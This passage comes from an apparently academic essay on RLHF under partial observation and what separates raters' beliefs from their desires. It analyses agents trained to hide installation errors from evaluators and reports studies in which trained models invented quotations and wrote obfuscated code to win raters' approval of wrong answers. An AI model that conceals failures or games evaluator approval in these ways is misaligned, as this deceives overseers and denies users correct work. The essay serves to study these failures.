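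*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) restates the result as an inequality. It defines a policy's evaluation error as $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. From the best policy to the one that training picks, this error must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. With the trusting evaluator, the error rises from 0 to 4 and the true return falls by 2.5. With the suspicious evaluator, the error rises from −8 to 0 and the true return falls by 2.

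An error that is the same for every policy therefore does no harm. If an evaluator overrated every policy by 3, training would still lead to the best one. Errors do harm when they favour one policy over another. If a developer could show that these errors never exceed some small amount, they would know that the trained policy falls short of the best one for the evaluator by at most that amount.

Both failures can occur together. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, and each is equally likely. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful attempt leaves the same log as not trying. Trying with ordinary logging is the best policy, with an average return of 3. But suppose an evaluator who sees a log with no errors is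 90% confident that NumPy is installed. Not trying then looks worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, although it is worth only 1. Trying with ordinary logging looks worth 2.75, because half the time it leaves a visible error. Training therefore favors not trying. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. Switching to it also removes the slight underestimation of the best policy while lowering the true return from 3 to 1, so it counts as overjustification too.

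If the evaluator is only 10% confident, training instead selects a long report proving that NumPy is installed, even though the evaluator would give up 1 point not to have to read it. The attempt with the report is worth 2.5 and looks worth 2.5 to the evaluator, while a silent log looks worth only 1.5. The evaluator loses half a point because they trusted the agent too little.

### What the evaluator loses

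A Humean will ask what the evaluator has lost in these examples. If we set $r = 0$ for the trusting evaluator, a hidden failure is no worse than an open one, and both ways of trying CUDA are worth 3.5. A silent log looks worth $1 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$, so hiding looks worth 5.5 and training still picks it. This meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any loss of return, but the theorem doesn't apply because hiding is now one of the optimal policies.

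On the Humean view, the evaluator still makes a factual error when they rate a hidden failure above an open one, since they would stop preferring the hidden one if they knew what had happened. But training on that error frustrates none of their desires. Someone who thinks concealment is bad for the evaluator anyway has to say either that the evaluator minds it, in which case $r$ isn't zero, or that something can be bad for a person regardless of what they want.

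Concealment can still do indirect harm when $r = 0$. The evaluator doesn't mind that the agent hides its failures, but hiding them can make an attempt look better than stopping when it is actually worse. If the installation works only 20% of the time, stopping is worth 1 and a hidden attempt is worth −1. With $p_H = 0.2$, stopping looks worth 0 to the evaluator and the hidden attempt looks worth $0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2.2$.

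People might have different reasons for minding a hidden failure. One person expects to waste an afternoon working out why their programs won't run, so their dislike is a derived desire. Another hates having failures hidden from them even when it does them no harm, which is an intrinsic desire. The model combines both into the single number $r$. Suppose the first person is mistaken, because any program that needs CUDA will immediately report that it is missing. Their $r$ is then too high by their own standards. This is an instrumental error, but the model can't represent it as one because it treats G as correct by definition. A Humean should therefore take G to be the return after correcting any false beliefs behind the derived desires.

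How much a record misleads the evaluator is also a poor guide to how much they lose. Lang and colleagues show this with four actions. A and B leave the same record, and so do C and D. The evaluator considers the two actions behind each record equally likely. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, C is worth 2 and D is worth 0, but an attempt at A turns into D half the time. An attempt at A is then worth only 5, so B is the best choice. Training also selects B, which looks worth 9, so the evaluator gets the best available result even though they overestimate its value by 1.

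The opposite can happen if B is terrible. Let A be worth 10, B −20, C 6 and D 4, and suppose an attempt at D occasionally turns into B. The record shared by A and B looks worth −5, and the record shared by C and D looks worth 5. Training picks C, which is better than it looks, but the evaluator misses out on A because they can't tell it from B.

### A partial view without an error

Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator with the same limited view could judge every policy correctly on average, so the limited view alone doesn't explain all this. Their proof assumes an ideal evaluator who knows exactly what policy the agent follows and how its environment works, and who updates their beliefs by the laws of probability. For this evaluator, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$.

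Suppose an agent stops in half of its runs and tries to install CUDA with errors hidden in the other half, with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 5$. In 100 typical runs, it stops 50 times, installs CUDA 25 times and hides a failure 25 times. An evaluator who knows these rates sees 75 silent logs and believes that each has a one-in-three chance of hiding a failure, so they value each at $1 - 10/3$, or about −2.33. This is too high for a hidden failure, which is worth −9, and too low for a stopped run, which is worth 1. But their total for the 75 silent logs is −175, which is the true total for 50 stops and 25 hidden failures. The 25 successes add 275, so the evaluator's average for the policy is 1, which is correct.

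This evaluator is no better than the trusting one at telling silent logs apart. Each rating is a calibrated guess, and some are wrong, but the errors don't favour one policy over another. The evaluator could ignore the logs and calculate the average from what they know of the policy. The case is unrealistic, as Lang and colleagues say, but it shows that a partial view isn't in itself an error.

Even an evaluator who reasons ideally may not have a good view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games (2024)* studies a person and an AI assistant who each make their own observations. According to Lang and Forré, the person in that work forms rational beliefs based on the policy they expect the assistant to follow, but the assistant can still make them less certain about what is going on.

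### When training makes an old belief false

The trusting evaluator's belief may have been reasonable before training. Suppose that in 100 runs the untrained agent tries CUDA openly 40 times, stops 40 times and hides errors 20 times. Half of the hidden attempts fail, so 10 of the 50 silent logs come from failed attempts, which is the 20% the evaluator expects. The evaluator therefore correctly estimates the average value of the agent's behaviour as 2.

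Given a silent log and an open failure, this evaluator prefers the silent log, which is worth −1 on average, while the open failure is worth −4. The Humean view doesn't count this calibrated guess as an error, but training on the resulting preference rewards the agent for hiding errors. After training, the agent hides errors every time, and every silent log conceals a failure. The evaluator's 20% is now a false belief, although they haven't changed their mind about anything, and the agent's behaviour looks worth 5 to them when it is worth 1.

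The original ratings were accurate guesses about the untrained agent. The developer was wrong about means, because they used those ratings to build a different agent, to which the ratings no longer applied. Less accurate ratings would have worked better. An evaluator who suspected a hidden failure 60% of the time would have overestimated how often the untrained agent hid failures, and that false belief would have led them to prefer an open failure to a typical silent log. But training on their ratings would have produced an agent that logs openly, worth 3.5.

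Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of belief, namely what raters expect an agent to be capable of. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. A rater who assumes that the trained car will do so may prefer a clip of the short road, and the trained car may then go over the edge. The paper defines ideal beliefs as those that lead raters to give the ratings that would produce the best possible agent after training. It doesn't suggest that anyone could work out these beliefs in practice, but the definition implies that a rater should have the future agent in mind rather than the present one. The experiments also indicate that beliefs about an agent's abilities influence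 people's preferences.

One remedy is to collect new ratings as the agent changes, which works for the trusting evaluator. If they learn that every silent log now hides a failure, they will value silent logs at −9. Hiding will then appear to be worth 1, its true value, and further training will switch the agent to open logging.

It doesn't work so well when the installation is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the agent already does the right thing by always stopping, and the evaluator knows this. The evaluator correctly values a silent log at 1, and the reward model learns that score. But it gives a hidden attempt an average of 3, because such an attempt sometimes produces a success message and otherwise leaves a silent log. Further training will therefore make the agent hide errors. When the evaluator finds out, they will value silent logs at −9, and training will shift the agent to open attempts,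 worth −1. Silent logs then stop appearing, so the evaluator has no chance to become less suspicious of them.

The ideal reasoner would avoid this by changing their view of silent logs as soon as the agent changed its behaviour. A reward model can't, because it gives a silent log the same score until someone retrains it. Accurate beliefs about the present agent are therefore not enough to guide training, even if the developer updates them between rounds.

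Changes in the agent also cause a more familiar problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* points out that developers fit a reward model to the behaviour of an early policy and then use it to score later ones. As the policy moves away from that early behaviour, the reward model matches people's judgements less well, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Developers can improve the reward model so that it matches those judgements better. This differs from the installation example, where the reward model already matches people's judgements perfectly but those judgements are out of date.

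### What the mathematics leaves out

The model assumes that the record depends only on what happened, not on what the agent tells the evaluator. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they aren't. Reports like this are common because people often judge an agent's work by its own summary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* proves a related result for agents that answer questions. If evaluators make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will answer with what the evaluator would believe rather than the truth.

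The evaluator's way of reading a record is also fixed in advance. The agent can choose which record to leave, but it can't make the evaluator more trusting, as a chatbot could in the simulated shop of *RLHS*. There, a language model played customers who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. They rated the conversation before finding out whether their purchase met their needs. As the chatbot was trained on these ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed a screen with 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although neither did. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment is evidence about what such ratings reward, not about how easily people are fooled.

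The customers' ratings were also partly forecasts, but in the installation example the episode ends before anyone rates it. The model could include later events if its episodes were longer.

An evaluator reading a log of several thousand lines also can't realistically assign a probability to every possible episode, so Lang and Forré work with beliefs about features instead. They add that some evaluators may understand exactly what happened but be unable to say how much they value it.

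Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate average returns and choose by the standard rule. They consider this assumption generous and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice, which seems fair for hurried or careless evaluators. Sugden's objection to the idea of mistaken preferences is more serious, because every error in the model is a difference between the observed return and G. If an evaluator has no settled view of how bad a hidden failure is, then $r$ has no definite value, and in some cases there will be no fact about which policy was best for them. The trusting evaluator's case mostly avoids this problem, because open logging is better than hiding there for any $r$ above zero, so the evaluator only has to mind hidden failures to some degree.

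The developer in the model takes every rating at face value. A developer who knew what evaluators believed could interpret their ratings in light of those beliefs, but Lang and colleagues prove that this may still not fully determine what the evaluators want.

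## Whether beliefs and desires can be told apart in the ratings

A Humean can't say whether a rating is an error without knowing how much of it came from the evaluator's beliefs and how much from her desires, and a developer usually has only the rating. Suppose an evaluator gives a program 5 points. She may be certain that it works and value a working program at 5, or she may think it has an even chance of working and value a working program at 10. If the program turns out to be broken, she had a false belief in the first case, but in the second she may have made a calibrated guess. The score is the product of the probability she assigns to the program working and the value she places on a working program, and the developer can't recover both from the score alone.

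### Opposite desires behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes everything involved in that step, such as reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They then suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask which combinations of planner and reward function would produce that behaviour.

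Any reward function can fit a person's choices if it is combined with the right assumption about how the person chooses. If Tom always picks tea over coffee, he may love tea and be good at getting what he wants, love coffee and always choose against what he wants, or want nothing and pick tea by reflex. Watching him for longer won't show which is true, because all three explanations predict the same choices.

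The standard choice rule for training has the same problem. For any two episodes,

$$\sigma(\beta(G - G')) = \sigma((-\beta)((-G) - (-G'))).$$

A rater who values two answers at 3 and 2, with $\beta = 1$, picks the first 73% of the time. So does a rater who values them at −3 and −2, with $\beta = -1$, although this rater wants the second answer more. Developers rule out the second case by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. That is surely true of most raters, but ratings alone can't confirm it, however many developers collect.

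When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Adding two minus signs turns a sensible account into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest of all, such as that Tom wants nothing, or that he always wants to do exactly what he does. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and these contain little else. The proofs apply to programming languages in which steps like changing a sign take little code.

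Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, because they have to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of how much each person really wanted the chocolate would need to include the strength of many such effects. This part of their argument is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than a proof.

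Acting on the wrong account of a rater's beliefs and desires could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, without assumptions about the planner, an AI system can't avoid this risk by choosing cautiously. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its shortfall in reward is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an instance of Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison isn't quite right for a Humean subjectivist, who thinks that what Tom wants is a fact about Tom. The observer is trying to infer one fact from others, and an "ought" comes in only when someone concludes that an AI system should give Tom what he wants. But the observer still needs a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative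 assumptions because the premises concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

A Humean seems to have a good reason to dismiss the perfect opposites. On a common philosophical view, part of wanting something is tending to do what you believe will bring it about. If Tom has spent his life doing whatever he believes will keep coffee away from him, he doesn't want coffee, and it would be wrong to describe him as a coffee lover who plans terribly.

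The premise about Tom doesn't help with less extreme rivals, such as the rater who likes long answers for their own sake and the one who wrongly takes length as a sign of quality. Both do what they believe will serve their desires, and both click on the longer answer, so we can't use the premise to tell which of them is making a mistake.

### Guessing at beliefs and desires together

One approach is to write down the assumptions people use when they interpret each other and let a program reason from them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for people walking to lunch in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program considers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, whether they give in to nearby temptations, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each walker would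 be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find which walkers are most probable.

In one case, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and wrongly believed the shop was open. The program doesn't choose between these explanations, but it does work out which desires go with which beliefs. The route is evidence of a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if the walker knew the shop was closed.

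Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same walk in their own words. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely explanations, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above resistance to temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, because going there looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Of the 50 people, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is too close to an even split to be good evidence that people reason as the program does, but it suggests that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what they want most.

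The program can do this because its short list of possible walkers includes people who are ignorant, weak-willed or erratic, but nobody who systematically avoids what they want. Leaving such people out is an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify. Evans and colleagues also judge the program by whether it agrees with human observers, though they say future work should find another standard. If most observers wrongly assume that raters who pick long answers are looking for quality, a program that matches those observers will make the same mistake.

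### What stays hidden when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues ask how much of the evaluator's return the developer could work out from the ratings if the developer knew exactly what the evaluator believes. They write the beliefs as a matrix $B$, with a row for each record the evaluator might see and a column for each episode that might have happened. Here is a small one for the CUDA installation. In this example, the evaluator thinks that a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, and that a success message is equally likely to come from an agent that suppressed errors as from one that didn't.

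| Log | Agent stops | Hidden failure | Open failure | Success, errors logged | Success, errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the evaluator values the five episodes at 1, −9, −4, 11 and 11. Multiplying each row by these values and summing gives the observed returns, which are −1 for the silent log, −4 for the error message and 11 for the success message. The ratings would be exactly the same if the last two episodes were worth 1 and 21, since their average would still be 11. An evaluator with those values would strongly favor suppressing errors during a successful installation.

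A developer therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the evaluator minds the agent suppressing errors when the task succeeds. If the installation works half the time, a developer who settled on the values 1 and 21 would wrongly conclude that an open attempt is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-4) = -1.5$ and a hidden one $0.5 \times 21 + 0.5 \times (-9) = 6$. The developer would then train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

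The general result describes every change of this sort. The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains all the changes to the returns that leave every observed return the same. Adding 10 to one kind of success and subtracting 10 from the other is in the kernel here. But some changes in the kernel may be impossible for another reason. If the return of an episode is the sum of rewards for its separate steps, then episodes that share steps must have related returns. $\Gamma$ is the matrix that adds up the rewards, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains all the sets of returns that some choice of rewards could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a set of returns $\tilde{G}$ fits the evaluator's choices if and only if

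$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. They call $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the ambiguity. It contains the differences between possible desires that no amount of feedback would reveal. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the evaluator's returns up to that constant.

Steps shared between episodes can remove the ambiguity, as in the NumPy installation. The evaluator is 90% sure that a log without errors means success, and she values that log at 5.5. From this value alone, the developer can't tell how much she values either a success or stopping after Python. But other logs leave no doubt about what happened. She values doing nothing at 0, a failed attempt at NumPy without Python at −1, and Python followed by a failed attempt at NumPy at 0. Comparing the last two shows that Python adds 1, so installing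 Python and stopping is worth 1. A successful NumPy installation must then be worth $(5.5 - 0.1 \times 1)/0.9 = 6$, which is correct. In the CUDA example, each kind of success gets its value from a step that occurs in no other episode, so comparing other episodes doesn't help.

Sugden doubts that there is any settled preference to find. This ambiguity is different, because the evaluator in the CUDA example may have a definite attitude to suppressed errors that the developer can't see in her ratings. A Humean can say that some ratings are errors even if nobody could tell from the ratings alone.

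The developer can also get more evidence by changing what the evaluator believes. At a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values a silent log at −1. Many pairs of values fit this rating, such as 1 for stopping and −9 for a hidden failure, or −1 for both. Suppose the developer shows her that the agent now hides failures more often, so her estimate rises to 60% and her value for a silent log drops to −5. Then a hidden failure must be 10 worse for her than stopping, and only 1 and −9 fit both ratings. The second rating in effect adds a row to the matrix. The same method could separate the two raters who pick long answers. If the developer shows both that long answers are often padded and wrong, the rater who used length as a sign of quality should change her choices, while the one who likes length should not.

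This uses the correction test as a measurement. It assumes that the information changes the evaluator's beliefs but not her desires, which is reasonable when the information is a figure about log files but less so when it comes from a year on a cancer ward.

### Whether modelling the beliefs helps

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. They fitted one reward model in the ordinary way, as if the evaluator had seen everything, and another that took the beliefs into account, then calculated the policy that maximised each model's reward. Ordinary training failed in all four settings, while modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three.

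| Setting | Ordinary training | Training with beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; evaluator gives a hidden failure 50% on seeing a silent log | Hides errors | Hides errors | Try openly |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; evaluator gives a hidden failure 90% | Tries openly | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; evaluator is 90% confident that a log without errors means success | Doesn't try | Tries with ordinary logging | Try with ordinary logging |
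| NumPy works 50% of the time; evaluator is 10% confident | Tries and writes a long report | Tries with ordinary logging | Try with ordinary logging |

The theorem predicts both NumPy results, since that example has no ambiguity. Both CUDA settings are ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does. Knowing an evaluator's beliefs therefore may not improve behaviour unless the developer also has a sensible way to choose among the desires that still fit the ratings.

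In the lucky case, the agent does what the evaluator wants by stopping, but the silent log looks worth −4.4 to her because she thinks a failure probably occurred without being shown. If the developer later trained the agent on her thumbs-downs at face value, the training would undo the improvement.

In practice, developers know people's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief matrix leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. The bound is proportional to the error in the matrix and to the size of the true returns. It also depends, sometimes heavily, on how easily the matrix can be inverted. Suppose a developer assumes that the first NumPy evaluator is 80% confident when she is really 90% confident. The developer will calculate that she values a successful installation at $(5.5 - 0.2)/0.8$, or about 6.6,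 instead of 6. The suspicious evaluator is only 10% confident and values the same log at 1.5. If the developer assumes 5%, the calculated value is $(1.5 - 0.95)/0.05 = 11$. The error in the assumed belief is half as large as before, but the result is nearly twice the true value, because her rating depends very little on how much she would like a success she hardly believes in.

### What an episode contains, what the evaluator thinks it contains, and what she likes

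Lang and Forré ask the same question about beliefs about features instead of whole episodes. The developer knows which features each episode has, which ones the evaluator believes it has, and how she rates what she sees. The developer then tries to work out how much she likes each feature.

In the simplest example, a developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice. The features that matter are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice rates four stories.

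| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings show that she values non-linear stories at 2 and moral lessons at −1, since no other pair of numbers fits both. The first rating then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and the third gives 1 for scariness. The developer can predict that she would give 3 to a scary, non-linear story with no moral, although she has never heard one. If the developer had already known that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three of the ratings would have been enough.

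Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the evaluator's beliefs cover enough ground. Write $\lambda(\xi)$ for the features that an episode $\xi$ really has, and $\epsilon(o)$ for the features the evaluator believes are present when she sees observation $o$. The developer can recover the returns if there are numbers $Z_{\xi o}$ such that, for every episode,

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o).$$

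The developer must be able to build every real list of features by adding and subtracting multiples of lists that the evaluator has at some point believed. Combining her ratings in the same way then gives the true returns. If the developer knows nothing in advance about what she likes, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The condition doesn't require the rater's beliefs to be true. Suppose a rater gives 2 to a valid program because she misses a security vulnerability in it. In a similar program she notices the vulnerability and gives −3. A developer who knows what she noticed can infer that she values a vulnerability at −5, and that the first program was also worth −3 to her. If she had missed every vulnerability, her ratings would have been equally consistent with her liking them. A rater who mistakenly sees a vulnerability in a safe program and marks it down provides as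 much information about her values as one who notices a real vulnerability.

This helps the Humean's case. The evaluators who approved the robot hand's fake grasp accurately showed that they wanted the ball grasped. The training went wrong because it credited their approval to what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré suggest crediting it to the grasp the evaluators believed had happened, so that a factual error does no harm.

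The scheme has trouble distinguishing a false belief from the absence of a belief, which matters to the Humean. The believed extent of a vulnerability is zero whether a rater overlooks it or carefully checks and wrongly concludes that there is none. She clearly has a false belief only in the second case. This makes no difference for recovering desires, but a developer who wanted to know which ratings were errors in Hume's sense would also have to ask whether the rater had formed a belief about the vulnerability.

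The developer's choice of features also determines where belief ends and desire begins, before anyone looks at the ratings. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, goodness, can always fit the ratings. In this model, the evaluator wants only goodness and has a belief about how much of it each episode has, so every misleading rating comes from a false belief about that amount. They set the model aside because a developer would already have to know the true returns to use it. But it is close to Parfit's view that people can be wrong about what is worth wanting. A Humean would insist on features like "the program runs" and treat the rest of the rating as desire. The ratings fit both models, so the developer can't use them to choose between the two.

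### When nobody can list the features

No developer has a full list of what an evaluator pays attention to. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different, richer list can be used instead. They say that one model of the evaluator covers another if, for any desires the second allows, the first allows desires that give every episode the same return and every observation the same rating. If a model covers the evaluator's true one and leaves no ambiguity, the developer can use it to recover the returns without learning what the evaluator pays attention to.

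The paper's example is a robot hand that can press a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator treats mirror images as the same because she doesn't care which way round the scene is. The developer's model lists all sixteen arrangements of hand and button separately. This model covers hers, and it leaves no ambiguity about what she values as long as the developer assumes that mirror images have the same value and that only pressing the button can matter to her. Without the assumption about mirror images, the developer can't tell from the ratings what she values. She sees the grid from below, so for all the developer can tell, she might like a press in one arrangement and dislike it equally in the mirror image that looks the same to her.

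A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it is at least as ambiguous. Each feature added as a precaution is another thing the evaluator might like or dislike without the ratings showing it.

Lang and Forré suggest building the richer model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which would supply both the features of an episode and an estimate of what the evaluator believes about it. They are encouraged by work on sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts people can understand from the internal activity of language models. If people's concepts are simple combinations of the AI model's, the AI model's features could stand in for theirs. The proposal has no experiments to support it, and it relies on an AI model to estimate what evaluators believe, which is risky if the evaluators are judging a similar model with the same blind spots.

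### Wanting things that may not be there

Even a very rich model assumes that whatever the evaluator cares about has some counterpart in the real episode. Wentworth (2020) questions this assumption in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines ranking pictures of possible worlds shown to him by an AI system. In one world, there is a genocide in a country he has hardly heard of. Unless the system points it out, he probably won't notice, and he will rank that world about as high as one without a genocide, although he would much prefer the one without.

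So far this resembles the missed vulnerability, and the same remedy could work. If he ranks other pictures in which he does notice a genocide, his ranking will show how he feels about it. But the developer must already know something about his values to know that genocide is a feature worth showing him.

More fundamentally, Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which are things they infer or suppose but don't observe directly. Some of these may not exist. Suppose Rosa's household robot lights incense every evening, and she rates this 4 because she believes it pleases her grandmother's ghost. Hume would call her desire for the incense unreasonable, since his first example of an unreasonable passion is one based on a belief in something that doesn't exist. Lang and Forré's scheme can also express this verdict, because no episode really pleases a ghost, so the feature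 "pleases the ghost" adds nothing to the return.

It is less clear what Rosa wants instead. She may like the incense itself, or value it as a way of remembering her grandmother, in which case the robot should carry on. As long as she believes in the ghost, she thinks every stick of incense pleases it, so the two features always appear together in her beliefs. Her rating of 4 could be 4 for the ghost and 0 for the incense, or the other way round. The true value of lighting the incense is therefore 0 or 4, and we can't tell which from her ratings. The developer could find out only by getting her to consider the two separately, for instance by asking what she would want if there were no ghost, and she may not know.

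Some things people value could correspond to more than one fact about the world. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a thumbs-up every night because, she says, it understands her. She may mean that its replies suit her situation, which may well be true, or that somebody is sharing her feelings, which is true only if the chatbot has feelings. A developer recording what really happened has to choose which of these counts as understanding, and that choice determines whether her thumbs-up was a factual error.

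A Humean would let the user decide, by asking what she would say if she knew how the chatbot worked. She might say that suitable replies were all she meant, or she might feel cheated. But she might find that she had never distinguished the two, and that her answer depends on how someone explains the chatbot to her. In that case, there is no fact about whether she had a false belief about the chatbot or a desire that it satisfied.

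## Whether raters are misled by answers they cannot check

Rosa's rating is hard to interpret because we don't know what she would want if there were no ghost. A rating is much easier to interpret when the rater has to say whether an answer is correct and earns more for judging correctly. Researchers who already know the correct answers can count how often such raters approve wrong ones. If they count again after training a model on approval, they can see whether the model has improved at the task or only at winning approval.

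### Three minutes with a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two tasks. In the reading task, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for it. Raters saw the argument alongside the whole passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

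Raters on the reading task had a financial reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Wen and colleagues kept 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, after dropping people who did badly in a practice round. The correct answers for the reading task came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

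The reward for training came from reward models and tests, not from these raters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a specialised reward model, trained on people's earlier judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

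| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before training | After training | All verdicts that were wrong, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Approval of wrong answers rose more, by 24.1 points on the reading task with the specialised reward model and 18.3 points on the programming task. The raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they tried just as hard with both. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

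Before training, the reading model's arguments often began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments supported the same answer throughout, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with few separate parts. Raters couldn't follow them and had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One rater was certain a program worked because it passed all four of their tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

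Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models got more answers right, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose far less. So the flaws in the reward, rather than training itself, seem to have made the wrong answers more convincing. In the theory of partial observation, approval corresponds to the observed return and correctness to the true return, so the main result is a case of deceptive inflation.

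### Which of these approvals were errors

Suppose a rater approves a wrong answer because of a quotation that the model made up. If we tell the rater that the quotation isn't in the passage, they will withdraw their approval, because they wanted the correct verdict. The approval was therefore a factual error by the correction test. Some approvals were clearly errors of this kind. For example, one rater accepted an answer that relied on invented figures and wrote that the statistics showed it was correct.

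Other approvals may have been calibrated guesses by raters who ran out of time. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were, and after the model was trained, raters reported full confidence on more of the wrong reading answers. But reported confidence is poor evidence of what a rater believed, because claiming high confidence either affected their pay or carried no penalty. On the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if not, while one given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence, and $2 for admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the reported confidence levels as probabilities.

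Many raters probably relied on a rule of thumb, such as "a consistent argument with quotations is usually right". This worked fairly well for the untrained model, whose bad arguments tended to be inconsistent, but badly for the trained one. With the specialised reward model, raters' verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A rater who still thought the rule picked out correct answers was making an instrumental error. As in the software installation example, training had made a reasonable belief false, and nobody had told the raters.

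### The missing stories

The reading results have a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens before giving it to the model. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and in about 86 to 88% of the examples they did not.

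Without access to the passage, the reward model couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training usually couldn't work it out either, so it could only learn how to sound right. The training was much more restricted than the human study, in which raters had the whole passage when they judged the results.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

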